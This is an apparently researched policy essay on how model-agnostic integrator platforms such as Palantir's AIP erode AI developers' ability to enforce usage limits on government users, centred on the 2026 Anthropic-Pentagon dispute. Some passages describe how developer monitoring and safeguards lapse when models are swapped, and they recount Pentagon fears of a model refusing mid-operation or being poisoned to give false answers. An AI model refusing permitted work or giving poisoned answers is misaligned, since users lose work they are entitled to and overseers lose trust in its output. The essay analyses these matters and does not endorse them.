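# Model-Agnostic Integrator Platforms and AI Developers' Leverage over Government Use

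## Integrator platforms and how a developer's limits reach government users

An integrator platform is software that builds AI models into the working tools of a large organisation. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, sells such software to military and intelligence agencies. Users ask questions about their own data, and a large language model from an outside company helps answer them. Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, meaning that it can run models from several companies behind one interface, so a customer can replace Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT or xAI's Grok without buying a new platform.

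Some AI developers refuse to let governments use their models for certain purposes. Anthropic refuses to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which use lethal force without a human decision. Such a refusal gives a developer leverage only to the extent that the customer would lose something by switching suppliers, and interchangeable models should reduce that loss. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, came into conflict over those two uses, and the department began replacing Claude in systems that Palantir had built around it.

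### Four parties and one request

An AI model usually reaches government officials through two companies besides its developer. The developer trains the foundation model, a general-purpose system that other companies build on. A cloud host supplies the computers that run it. An integrator builds the model into software for the government customer and usually holds the contract for that software.

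Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership on 7 November 2024. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud, including a managed service called SageMaker. Palantir offered the models to US defence and intelligence agencies through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), in an environment the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6. That level covers classified material up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was also available through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud.

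The Pentagon's best-documented use of this arrangement is Maven Smart System, its main software for intelligence and targeting. Palantir is the prime integrator. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir also owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers read unpublished Palantir documentation. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's later estimate of roughly 80,000 is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

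Suppose an analyst at a military command wants to know whether the vehicles in a week of drone footage are gathering for something. Much of the work happens before a language model is involved. Maven has already combined the feeds (US Central Command's version took in 179 data sources in 2024), and computer-vision models, which only recognise objects in images, have put a yellow box around each vehicle. The analyst types a question into the Maven interface. AIP, the layer that connects Maven to language models, passes the question and the relevant data to the model. When that model was Claude, it ran inside Palantir's accredited environment on Amazon's cloud, not on Anthropic's machines. The answer comes back through AIP to the analyst's screen.

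*Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, summarises BBC interviews in which people familiar with the work described analysts feeding satellite and drone imagery to Claude and other language models, which helped to pick out possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. In the same Maven interface, a user can then compare the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, order the strike and watch its effects.

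It is hard to say how much of this the language model does. People at Palantir told Albergotti that such models make up about 10% to 20% of a typical customised application. CSIS cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both claims can be true, since a small part of the software may produce a large gain in speed, but neither comes with a published measurement.

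A customer's ability to switch models depends on how many are available. The commercial version of AIP lets customers pick from a catalogue of models, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few were available. Claude was the first model from a leading developer on those networks.

### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer that wants to keep its model out of some uses can write the limit into a contract, train it into the model, enforce it with controls outside the model, or stop supplying the model. An integrator between the developer and the user changes who controls each of these measures. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the arrangement worked for Claude Gov, the models Anthropic made for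 national-security users. Much of that account rests on Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not dispute it.

**Contract and usage policy.** A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what customers may do with its model. The companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a special version of Anthropic's policy. By January 2026 this version was looser than the one for commercial customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The integrator's contract passes such terms on to the final user, an arrangement called flow-down. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model, so it would presumably have learned of a breach only from the integrator,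 the user or the press. Albergotti reports that flow-down also worried military planners, who feared that they might rely on a company like Palantir and discover in the middle of an operation that another company's terms ruled out the tool.

A model keeps its trained refusals on any platform, and a clause in the integrator's contract cannot switch them off. The developer therefore has more control over these limits than over the others, at least until the customer changes models. A developer's general rules can also restrict a government user by accident, as an episode in 2025 suggests. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Training or an outside filter could have been the cause. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

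It is less clear how far Anthropic had trained its two disputed limits into Claude Gov. The district court treated the restrictions on the Pentagon's use as purely contractual. The appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon held that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's summary. The difference matters because the parties can remove a contractual limit by deleting the clause, but a trained-in limit would remain in the model.

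Developers also run a safety stack of filters, monitoring and access controls around a model. On the commercial version of Claude, these safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores, so the safety stack gave Anthropic no control over how the model was used on a classified network.

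**Withdrawal.** A developer can end its contract or decline to supply the next version, but it may not be able to reach the copy already in use. The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government later abandoned that claim, though the appeals court still gave weight to Anthropic's training of the model and to the updates it could in theory send. Withdrawal is also not always the developer's choice. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move off Claude. The Pentagon instead threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, and when it did break with the company, it required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights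 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives up the option of withdrawal from the start.

The integrator is involved in all of this except training, which stays wholly with the developer. It signs the usage policy, runs the environment in which any monitoring takes place, and decides which models its software will connect to.

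### Societal-structure limits

Most of a developer's rules, such as those against fraud or help with a weapon, are meant to prevent harm to particular people. The two that Anthropic kept belong at least partly to another group, which can be called societal-structure limits because they restrict uses that would weaken the checks on those who hold power. Surveillance of a whole population and the use of force both once required many willing officials, and replacing those officials with a model removes their chance to refuse.

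Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one about reliability and the other about power. On reliability, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On power, he argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and in a January 2026 essay he called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" within democracies. A good enough model would remove the reliability objection, but the objection about power grows stronger as models improve, and only that kind makes a limit a societal-structure limit in the strict sense. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance clearly qualifies.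 Its ban on autonomous weapons rested more on reliability, at least in the emails to the Pentagon.

The special usage policy partly supports this. Anthropic dropped its objection to offensive cyber operations, which can plainly do harm, but kept its objection to surveillance of the government's own citizens. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position was that it "must be the one to decide" which functions are safe, "not a private company". This answer did not depend on whether either limit was wise.

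Developers publish such limits in their usage policies and in longer documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The public text may not be the one that binds a military user. Anthropic had a separate policy for the Pentagon's partners, and Claude Gov had its own safeguards. The two bans still applied because Anthropic chose to include them in the separate policy too.

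### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude became available on classified networks through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed agreements directly with developers. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

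That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that required that term in all the department's AI contracts.

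Accounts of Palantir's role differ. Officials monitoring the US raid that seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software. Soon afterwards, Albergotti reports, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular meetings, and the executive took the remarks as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Several people briefed on the matter said this led to the rupture. Anthropic called the account false and said it had raised no such concerns with any partner outside routine technical discussions.

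The court record does not settle what the two people said to each other, but it shows that the disagreement over terms began before early January, when Albergotti says the conflict started. Talks about GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025, and Amodei was exchanging emails on the subject with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December. At most, the conversation with Palantir hardened an existing disagreement. The episode still shows how the arrangement worked. The developer could not see how the military used its model, and it dealt with the military partly through a company that had its own contract to protect.

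On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation, which allows the government to exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The National Law Review reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

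In the months after the break, the Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, to put their models on classified networks. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic and set aside one designation. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, two to one.

By then the replacement was well advanced, though accounts differ on how far it had gone. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, a spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But the BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until the week before,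 and that it was built into Maven (BBC report published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael told CNBC that day that he still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to a secondhand account in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

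## How a platform swaps models and what this does to a developer's bargaining position

A model-agnostic platform has many parts besides the language model, and the integrator or the customer keeps most of them. A developer's leverage therefore depends on how much of the customer's work would have to change if the model were replaced.

### What the platform does

Suppose a government office receives hundreds of field reports a day and wants software that summarises each one and flags any that mention a certain port. An employee could build this tool in Palantir's AIP without writing code. Palantir's public documentation covers its commercial service and its government environments up to Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive but unclassified data, so the classified systems behind Maven may differ in some details.

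An administrator must enable a model family, such as Anthropic's Claude models, and accept its terms and conditions before anyone can use it. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, the administrator can also make a family available to only some of the organisations on a shared platform.

The employee then picks from a catalogue that includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In Palantir's *Model Catalog*, every new model starts with the label "experimental", which Palantir changes to "stable" once the model has enough capacity for everyday work and runs in all of AIP's applications. The employee can also give two models the same task and compare the answers.

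The field reports sit in a separate layer that Palantir calls the Ontology. It describes the customer's data as objects (a report, a ship, a port) and defines the actions that people or software can take on them, such as assigning a report to an analyst. Palantir's *AIP architecture* explains that the customer's permission rules apply to every operation, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. The model's developer has no part in setting those rules.

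Next the employee writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions that describe what a good summary contains. The employee also connects tools, which are small programs the model can use to look something up or change a record. Several such steps in a row make a workflow.

The common interface carries the prompt and the data to the model. In AIP's no-code applications, the employee chooses the model from a menu and never sees the technical differences between suppliers. Programmers see more of these differences because Palantir gives them separate connections for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each accepting requests in that developer's own format. The platform applies the same data rules and usage tracking to all four.

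Last, the employee tests the tool by collecting sample reports, stating what a correct summary must contain and running the tool on the reports. Palantir's *Run experiments* describes how AIP can try every combination of several models and prompts, so that the employee can compare cost and performance. Palantir's *Writing Effective Evals* recommends such tests partly because they let customers change models and "keep switching costs low".

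The Pentagon's GenAI.mil shares much less between models. It opened in December 2025 with only a military version of Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. By then it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). All three products are approved for Impact Level 5, as DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports. Users reach them through one website, but each has its own workspace. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* mentions custom GPTs in ChatGPT, reusable "playbooks" in Grok, and training for each product. An employee who had built a custom GPT would presumably have to rebuild it in Grok.

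USAi, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies, is closer to AIP. Programmers reach all its models through one interface, which follows OpenAI's format, and users can try the same prompt on several models. An agency signs a single agreement with USAi, so it avoids a separate contract and security review for each supplier.

### What carries over and what the customer must redo

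Suppose the office now has to move its report tool from Claude to GPT. The employee opens the tool's settings, picks GPT from the menu and publishes a new version. The reports, the permissions and the screen users see stay the same.

Code can be almost as easy to change. Palantir's *Model deprecation* gives an example in which newer programs refer to the model by an alias, so only one line has to change. Older programs name the model everywhere they use it. The example switches between two OpenAI models, though, and switching to another developer's model would probably take more work because the format of the requests could also change.

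An organisation with hundreds of workflows can swap the model in many of them at once. Palantir's *Announcements* (2026) describes a function, introduced on 17 November, that replaces one model with another across many data pipelines. The software prepares the change for each pipeline, and a person reviews it before it takes effect.

The organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old model. Palantir's migration software lists the tools that have called that model, but it leaves out any that nobody ran during the migration period. A tool kept for emergencies could therefore fail the first time someone needs it, unless staff have checked by hand, as Palantir advises.

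When a platform swaps models, prompts and workflows need more attention than settings. Instructions that produce good summaries from one model may produce poor ones from another. DigitalOcean, a commercial cloud company, tells customers who are changing models to review their prompts and run parallel tests before the old model is retired.

Models also differ in what they can do. USAi gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which can read scanned PDFs, and Llama, which cannot. The version of Grok 4.6 that Palantir offers on Amazon's government cloud lacks a function that forces answers into a fixed data format. If the next program in a workflow expects that format, someone has to rewrite the step.

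Some of the integrator's own features depend on particular models too. Customers can connect their own models to AIP, even on hardware with no outside connection. But according to Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*, some built-in assistants don't support these models, because Palantir has tested those assistants only with the models it supplies.

On a military network, the new model also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval for software. Hegseth's January memo calls for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release. But approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Approval in one setting may not count in another. The Army, for example, assesses the same software separately for its office network and for equipment in the field. Courtney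 argues that GenAI.mil could reduce the delay if the Pentagon approved the platform once instead of approving each model.

None of what users learn about a model's errors carries over to its replacement. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts go badly and which answers need a second look. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn worries that people will trust the replacement too readily at first. They may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Tests help only with the errors that testers thought to look for.

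These differences explain why people disagree about how hard it is to swap models. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". In *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, Gioino (2026) argued that losing Claude would force Palantir into a costly overhaul in the middle of its contracts. The source was talking about installation and Gioino about everything Palantir had built around the model, and neither gave figures.

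The customer would have to do some of the work of switching models anyway, because developers regularly retire old ones. Palantir's standard procedure is to warn customers, cut off the old model for short periods to expose any tools that still rely on it, and then remove it. A customer that stays with Anthropic still has to move from an old Claude to a new one and test its prompts again. The work of switching therefore gives a developer leverage only to the extent that moving to a rival takes more work than moving to the developer's own next model.

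### What happens to the developer's limits

A developer's usage policy covers only its own models, so it stops applying to a task once another developer's model performs it. If a government office switches its tool from Claude to GPT, OpenAI's terms apply to the tool instead of Anthropic's.

Replacing a model also removes the limits its developer trained into it. The new model has its own limits, which may be looser or stricter. Ordinary testing could favour the looser model, even if nobody in the office is trying to get around a limit. If the office scores models on how often they complete a task, a refusal counts as a failure, so the more compliant model scores higher.

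Swapping out a model also removes its developer's safeguards. OpenAI describes safeguards "at the model and platform level" for its models on GenAI.mil, and a user who switches from ChatGPT to Grok presumably loses both. On AIP, the developer may have little oversight even before a swap. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, the staff of an outside company that hosts a model cannot see customers' prompts or the answers, and the company keeps no copies.

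Threatening to withdraw a model gives a developer much less leverage, because the platform already has a procedure for models that become unavailable. If another approved model is ready, the platform moves workflows to it much as it would after a routine retirement. Otherwise, the workflows that rely on the withdrawn model stop working.

The integrator's controls stay in place whichever model is running. If the integrator or the customer set the platform's permissions to bar every AI tool from searching a certain set of Americans' records, that rule would remain after every swap. A developer cannot add such a rule itself and would have to persuade the integrator, whose main customer may be the agency that wants to run the search.

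### Replacing a supplier or choosing a model for each task

A customer that objects to a developer's limit can drop the developer entirely or send only the restricted task to another model.

Government services already encourage people to choose a model for each task, for reasons unrelated to limits. David Shive, a GSA official, told FedScoop that his agency wanted a "model garden" because models "all have different strengths and weaknesses". The Pentagon has a similar aim for GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop. In AIP, a tool's builder can make the model a setting that changes between runs.

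An agency might use Claude for translation, programming and drafting, then want to combine commercial location data to follow the movements of millions of Americans. Anthropic's policy forbids this use of Claude, so the agency could give the job to a model whose terms allow it. Anthropic would keep its customer and nobody would break its policy, but the surveillance would go ahead and Anthropic might never find out.

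Whether the limit has failed depends on its purpose. If the developer only wants to keep its own model out of a use, perhaps because the model is unreliable at it or the company does not want to take part, the limit still works. But a limit meant to protect societal structures works only if the use happens less often or not at all, and here the developer keeps its contract but can no longer block the use.

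A developer could try to regain the veto by refusing to supply its model at all unless the customer gives up the forbidden use with every model. This would demand far more than an ordinary usage policy, since it would govern what the customer does with other companies' products. Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude. In principle, the Pentagon could have kept Claude for permitted work and given the disputed tasks to another supplier once one was approved. Its decision to replace Anthropic suggests that it objected to a supplier setting terms at all, not only to losing two uses of one model.

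### An illustrative bargaining model

A simple calculation shows how a platform and close rivals together affect a developer's leverage. The numbers are invented and are not estimates about the Pentagon.

Let C be the cost to the customer of accepting a limit, meaning the value of the uses it gives up. Let L be the customer's loss if it loses the model:

L = (g × m) + s

Here g is the monthly capability gap, or how much worse off the customer is each month with the next-best model, m is the number of months until the rival closes that gap, and s is the one-off switching cost. All the costs are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The customer accepts the limit if C is smaller than L.

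Suppose accepting the limit costs the customer 50 (C). If a sole supplier is far ahead and the customer has built its systems around that supplier's model, the gap between that model and its replacement costs 10 a month for 12 months, and switching costs 60. Losing the model (L) then costs 10 × 12 + 60 = 180, so the customer accepts the limit. On a platform with close rivals, the gap costs 2 a month for 6 months and switching costs 10. L is then 2 × 6 + 10 = 22, which is less than C, so the customer would rather change models than accept the limit.

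Changing the rivals and the platform separately gives two more cases.

| Situation | Monthly gap (g) | Months (m) | Switching cost (s) | Loss (L) | Limit when C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rivals, no platform | 10 | 12 | 60 | 180 | Holds |
| Distant rivals, platform | 10 | 12 | 10 | 130 | Holds |
| Close rivals, no platform | 2 | 6 | 60 | 72 | Holds |
| Close rivals, platform | 2 | 6 | 10 | 22 | Fails |

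With these numbers, neither the platform alone nor close rivals alone would defeat the limit. The platform mainly reduces the switching cost, while competition between developers reduces the gap between their models and how long it lasts. A developer with a large lead can keep its leverage even on a platform built for easy swaps.

A developer's lead in model performance may be hard to keep. In August 2025 Zach Whitman, the GSA's AI chief, said that "every week you have a new model that is potentially outperforming another", FedScoop reported. If the leading models are that close, most of a developer's remaining leverage comes from the difficulty and expense of switching models, which a platform reduces.

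The outcome also depends on how much the customer wants the forbidden use. Even in the last case, a limit would hold if the customer lost less than 22 by accepting it. A developer with little leverage can therefore still keep a ban in the contract if the customer hardly wants to do what it forbids.

Security approval can give a developer leverage that its model's quality would not. If no rival has approval, a customer that drops the model loses its full value every month until a replacement is approved. Suppose the model is worth 20 a month and approval takes four months. The customer would lose 80 before it could use a rival, more than the 50 it would lose by accepting the developer's limit. Anthropic was in roughly this position while Claude was the only leading model on classified networks.

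The government can also reduce its loss by making the developer keep supplying the model during the switch, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In the sole-supplier case, six months of continued supply would cut L from 180 to 120.

Choosing a model for each task changes C, the customer's loss from accepting the developer's limit, instead of L. Suppose a rival's model can do the disputed task nearly as well, so that C falls from 50 to 5. The customer then signs even where L is only 22. The first developer gets its limit into the contract, but the customer carries out the forbidden use with the rival's model.

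### Why one permissive supplier is enough

The customer needs only one capable supplier that allows the use. Suppose each of n capable suppliers independently keeps the limit with probability 0.8. The probability that all of them keep it is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.8 for one supplier, 0.41 for four and 0.17 for eight.

The Pentagon gave contracts to four developers in July 2025. If each of four suppliers has an 80% chance of keeping the limit, and they decide independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one will drop it. Even if each supplier has a 95% chance of keeping the limit, the chance that at least one of eight will drop it is still about 34%.

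A capable open-weight model can make the other suppliers' decisions irrelevant, because nobody can withdraw it. The model may at first keep the refusals it was trained to make, but a customer with the parameters can train it further, which could remove them. Palantir says customers can use AIP to retrain their own private models.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a similar problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The paper considers a group whose members all want to do good, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each member estimates whether the action would be beneficial, and each estimate contains some error. If everyone follows their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. A harmful action then becomes more likely as the group grows, even if its members judge correctly on average.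 The paper compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. It proposes that members offset the effect by becoming less willing to act alone.

For AI suppliers, the action is selling without the limit. The philosophers' actors have good intentions and make honest mistakes, but a supplier may also drop a limit to win a contract, which makes a permissive supplier more likely. The curse causes harm only if selling without the limit is a mistake. An official who thinks the limit is wrong would see the same effect as protection against a single company's bad judgement.

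The suppliers are unlikely to make fully independent decisions, because they face the same laws, compete for the same staff and answer to the same public. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

If all suppliers always made the same choice, the probability that they all kept the limit would stay at 0.8 however many there were. If they made a common choice half the time and decided independently the other half, the probability would be 0.60 for four suppliers and 0.48 for eight, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 if they always decided independently.

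Correlation between suppliers' decisions does not always help preserve the limit, because it also makes them more likely to all drop it together. A government that demands the same term from every supplier creates this kind of pressure and also makes each one less likely to keep the limit. If each supplier's chance of keeping it fell from 0.8 to 0.5, four independent suppliers would all keep it only about 6% of the time.

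### What the model leaves out

The calculation covers only the customer's costs, but the developer also loses something by refusing. A threat to leave works only if the customer believes the developer can bear that loss. The government can make the loss far larger than the value of the contract, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

C is hard to measure because it may include more than the forbidden uses. Officials may believe that accepting one limit will encourage other suppliers to ask for more, or that no company should have a say in military decisions. C could then be very large even if they have no plans for the forbidden use, and they could refuse the limit even when the developer has a strong lead.

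The model also treats the government as a single buyer that adds up its costs correctly. In practice, the officials who negotiate terms do not rebuild the workflows or learn a new AI model's errors, so they may give those costs too little weight. The integrator also bears some of the cost, and it may protect its contract by pressing the developer to give way or the government to compromise.

A customer can make switching easier before a dispute starts by writing tests, getting a second model approved and keeping prompts that work with both models. Switching is hardest when an operation is already under way. A developer that used its leverage then would give the customer a strong reason to have a replacement ready next time.

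## The case for a government that can replace any supplier

A customer that can easily change models has little reason to accept a developer's limits, and some people who run or supply the Pentagon's AI think that is how it should be. In the 2026 dispute, the main defenders of this view were Hegseth, Michael, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp and its chief technology officer Shyam Sankar.

Sankar and Karp were also defending something Palantir sells. Sankar said in October that the ability to choose and switch models had been driving the company's commercial growth, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

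### What the January 2026 memo requires

Hegseth made the view official policy in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Four of its orders affect a developer's leverage:

- Within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July, officials must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
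- The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
- Officials must arrange with suppliers to have the latest models running within 30 days of public release, and must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models.
- Managers who buy AI systems must insist on replaceable components, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support".

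The contract language keeps a developer from writing its own limits into the deal, and replaceable components let the department drop a developer that won't sign. Neither order clearly covers a model that refuses a task because of its training. Hegseth came closer to addressing such models three days later, when he promised not to employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In the same speech, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law.

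Hegseth's main argument in the memo was the need for speed. He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument about who has the right to set limits became prominent in February, once the dispute with Anthropic was public.

### Elected officials and lawful force

Michael based his case on how American law is made. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He would not let one company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He said the department did want guardrails, but ones tuned for military work.

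Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which is partly sympathetic to Anthropic, points out that voters did not elect Amodei and cannot hold him to account. Someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's bans could still accept this point, because the next indispensable supplier might refuse to help defend an ally that most voters want to defend, and nobody could vote its chief executive out. Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026) reports that Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, said foreign policy decisions should stay "in the hands of the people".

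The democratic argument loses force when the government can buy the same thing elsewhere, because a company that won't sell its model for certain uses sets policy for the military only if the military has no other source. On 26 March, Rita Lin, the district judge in California, suspended the measures against Anthropic but noted that her order did not stop the department from moving to other AI providers (Lin, 2026). The democratic argument therefore gives the government a good reason to replace Anthropic, but much less reason to punish the company for refusing.

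Karp's position is narrower than Michael's. He thinks the military should have "wide license" to use AI, but that Silicon Valley should form a consortium and set its own limits on use by domestic agencies, as Mathews reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (2026). Those agencies answer to the same president and Congress as the Pentagon, so an argument based on elections would also count against the consortium. Karp treats the military differently because of foreign competition. He said he would favour very heavy legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build the same technology. He may not be far from Anthropic in principle on surveillance of Americans, though he maintained that the Pentagon had no plans to use the products at home.

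In an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Sankar compared AI to a car. The carmaker is responsible if the car is defective, but the owner is responsible for driving it into a neighbour's house. He wants the government to regulate what people do with AI, and he thinks existing law already covers much of that. His comparison still gives developers some say over use when they object that a model is defective. Anthropic made that kind of objection when it refused autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not reliable enough. Mass surveillance better fits Sankar's view that the user is responsible, since the model could work exactly as intended.

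### A tool that fails during an operation

After the raid on Maduro, Michael began to worry that Claude might refuse a request or stop working during the next such operation, putting troops at risk. He told Hegseth, and called the result "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how*). He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to give false answers.

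Some of these dangers were smaller than they sounded, and the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic might tamper with a delivered model. Claude could have refused a request unexpectedly, but so could any developer's model. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Amodei had also promised to keep Claude available during a move to another provider "for as long as required". Still, a commander could reasonably want more than a promise. A second approved model provides a fallback, and it would be just as useful if the first supplier had no ethical limits.

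Michael also complained that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department". He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited "25 pages of terms and conditions" and then spent three months taking Anthropic through scenarios the terms might block, such as hundreds of drones attacking a sleeping base or hypersonic missiles leaving 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions but wanted him to call whenever he needed a new one. Anthropic called this "patently false".

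The 25 pages describe the start of the talks, and by the end Anthropic had cut its restrictions to two. But Michael's examples are close to one of those two, the ban on fully autonomous weapons, which fire without a human decision. Such a ban has to deal with attacks that are too fast for a human to decide how to respond, and nobody can negotiate an exception in 90 seconds.

### Dependence on one supplier

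Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that would be slow or expensive to replace. It is a problem even when the supplier sets no limits on use, because the supplier can raise its prices, fall behind its rivals or go out of business.

Michael made this argument at a defence conference in March without discussing Anthropic's ethics. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we had one primary provider", which "doesn't work for any complex organization". Hegseth had made the same complaint about weapons makers in his SpaceX speech. He blamed "soaring costs, sluggish delivery and stagnant innovation" on the handful of contractors coming to dominate the industry after the Cold War.

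Anthropic's position was partly due to its rivals. According to Ma, Michael acknowledged that other developers had not pursued large organisations as aggressively as Anthropic or sent engineers to work alongside them. The department has since widened its choice of suppliers, including through agreements with Nvidia, SpaceX and others in May 2026.

Lock-in alone does not explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude. Michael said he wanted "ideally all options" and described Claude as particularly good at coding. He also wanted every supplier on "the same exact terms". A practical reason for this is that a model cannot serve as a backup for a task its terms forbid, but that reason applies only to the disputed tasks.

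### Private power over the state

A developer whose model the military cannot do without could demand not only limits on surveillance but also weaker regulation, or a say in which wars its model supports. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", The Washington Times reported. Toh and Mullins quote Michael's later conclusion that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company".

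This argument should appeal to people who worry that AI will concentrate power, because companies as well as governments can hold too much power. If one chief executive uses leverage over the government to prevent surveillance, the next could use the same leverage for a worse purpose. A government with several capable suppliers doesn't need to trust the motives of any of them.

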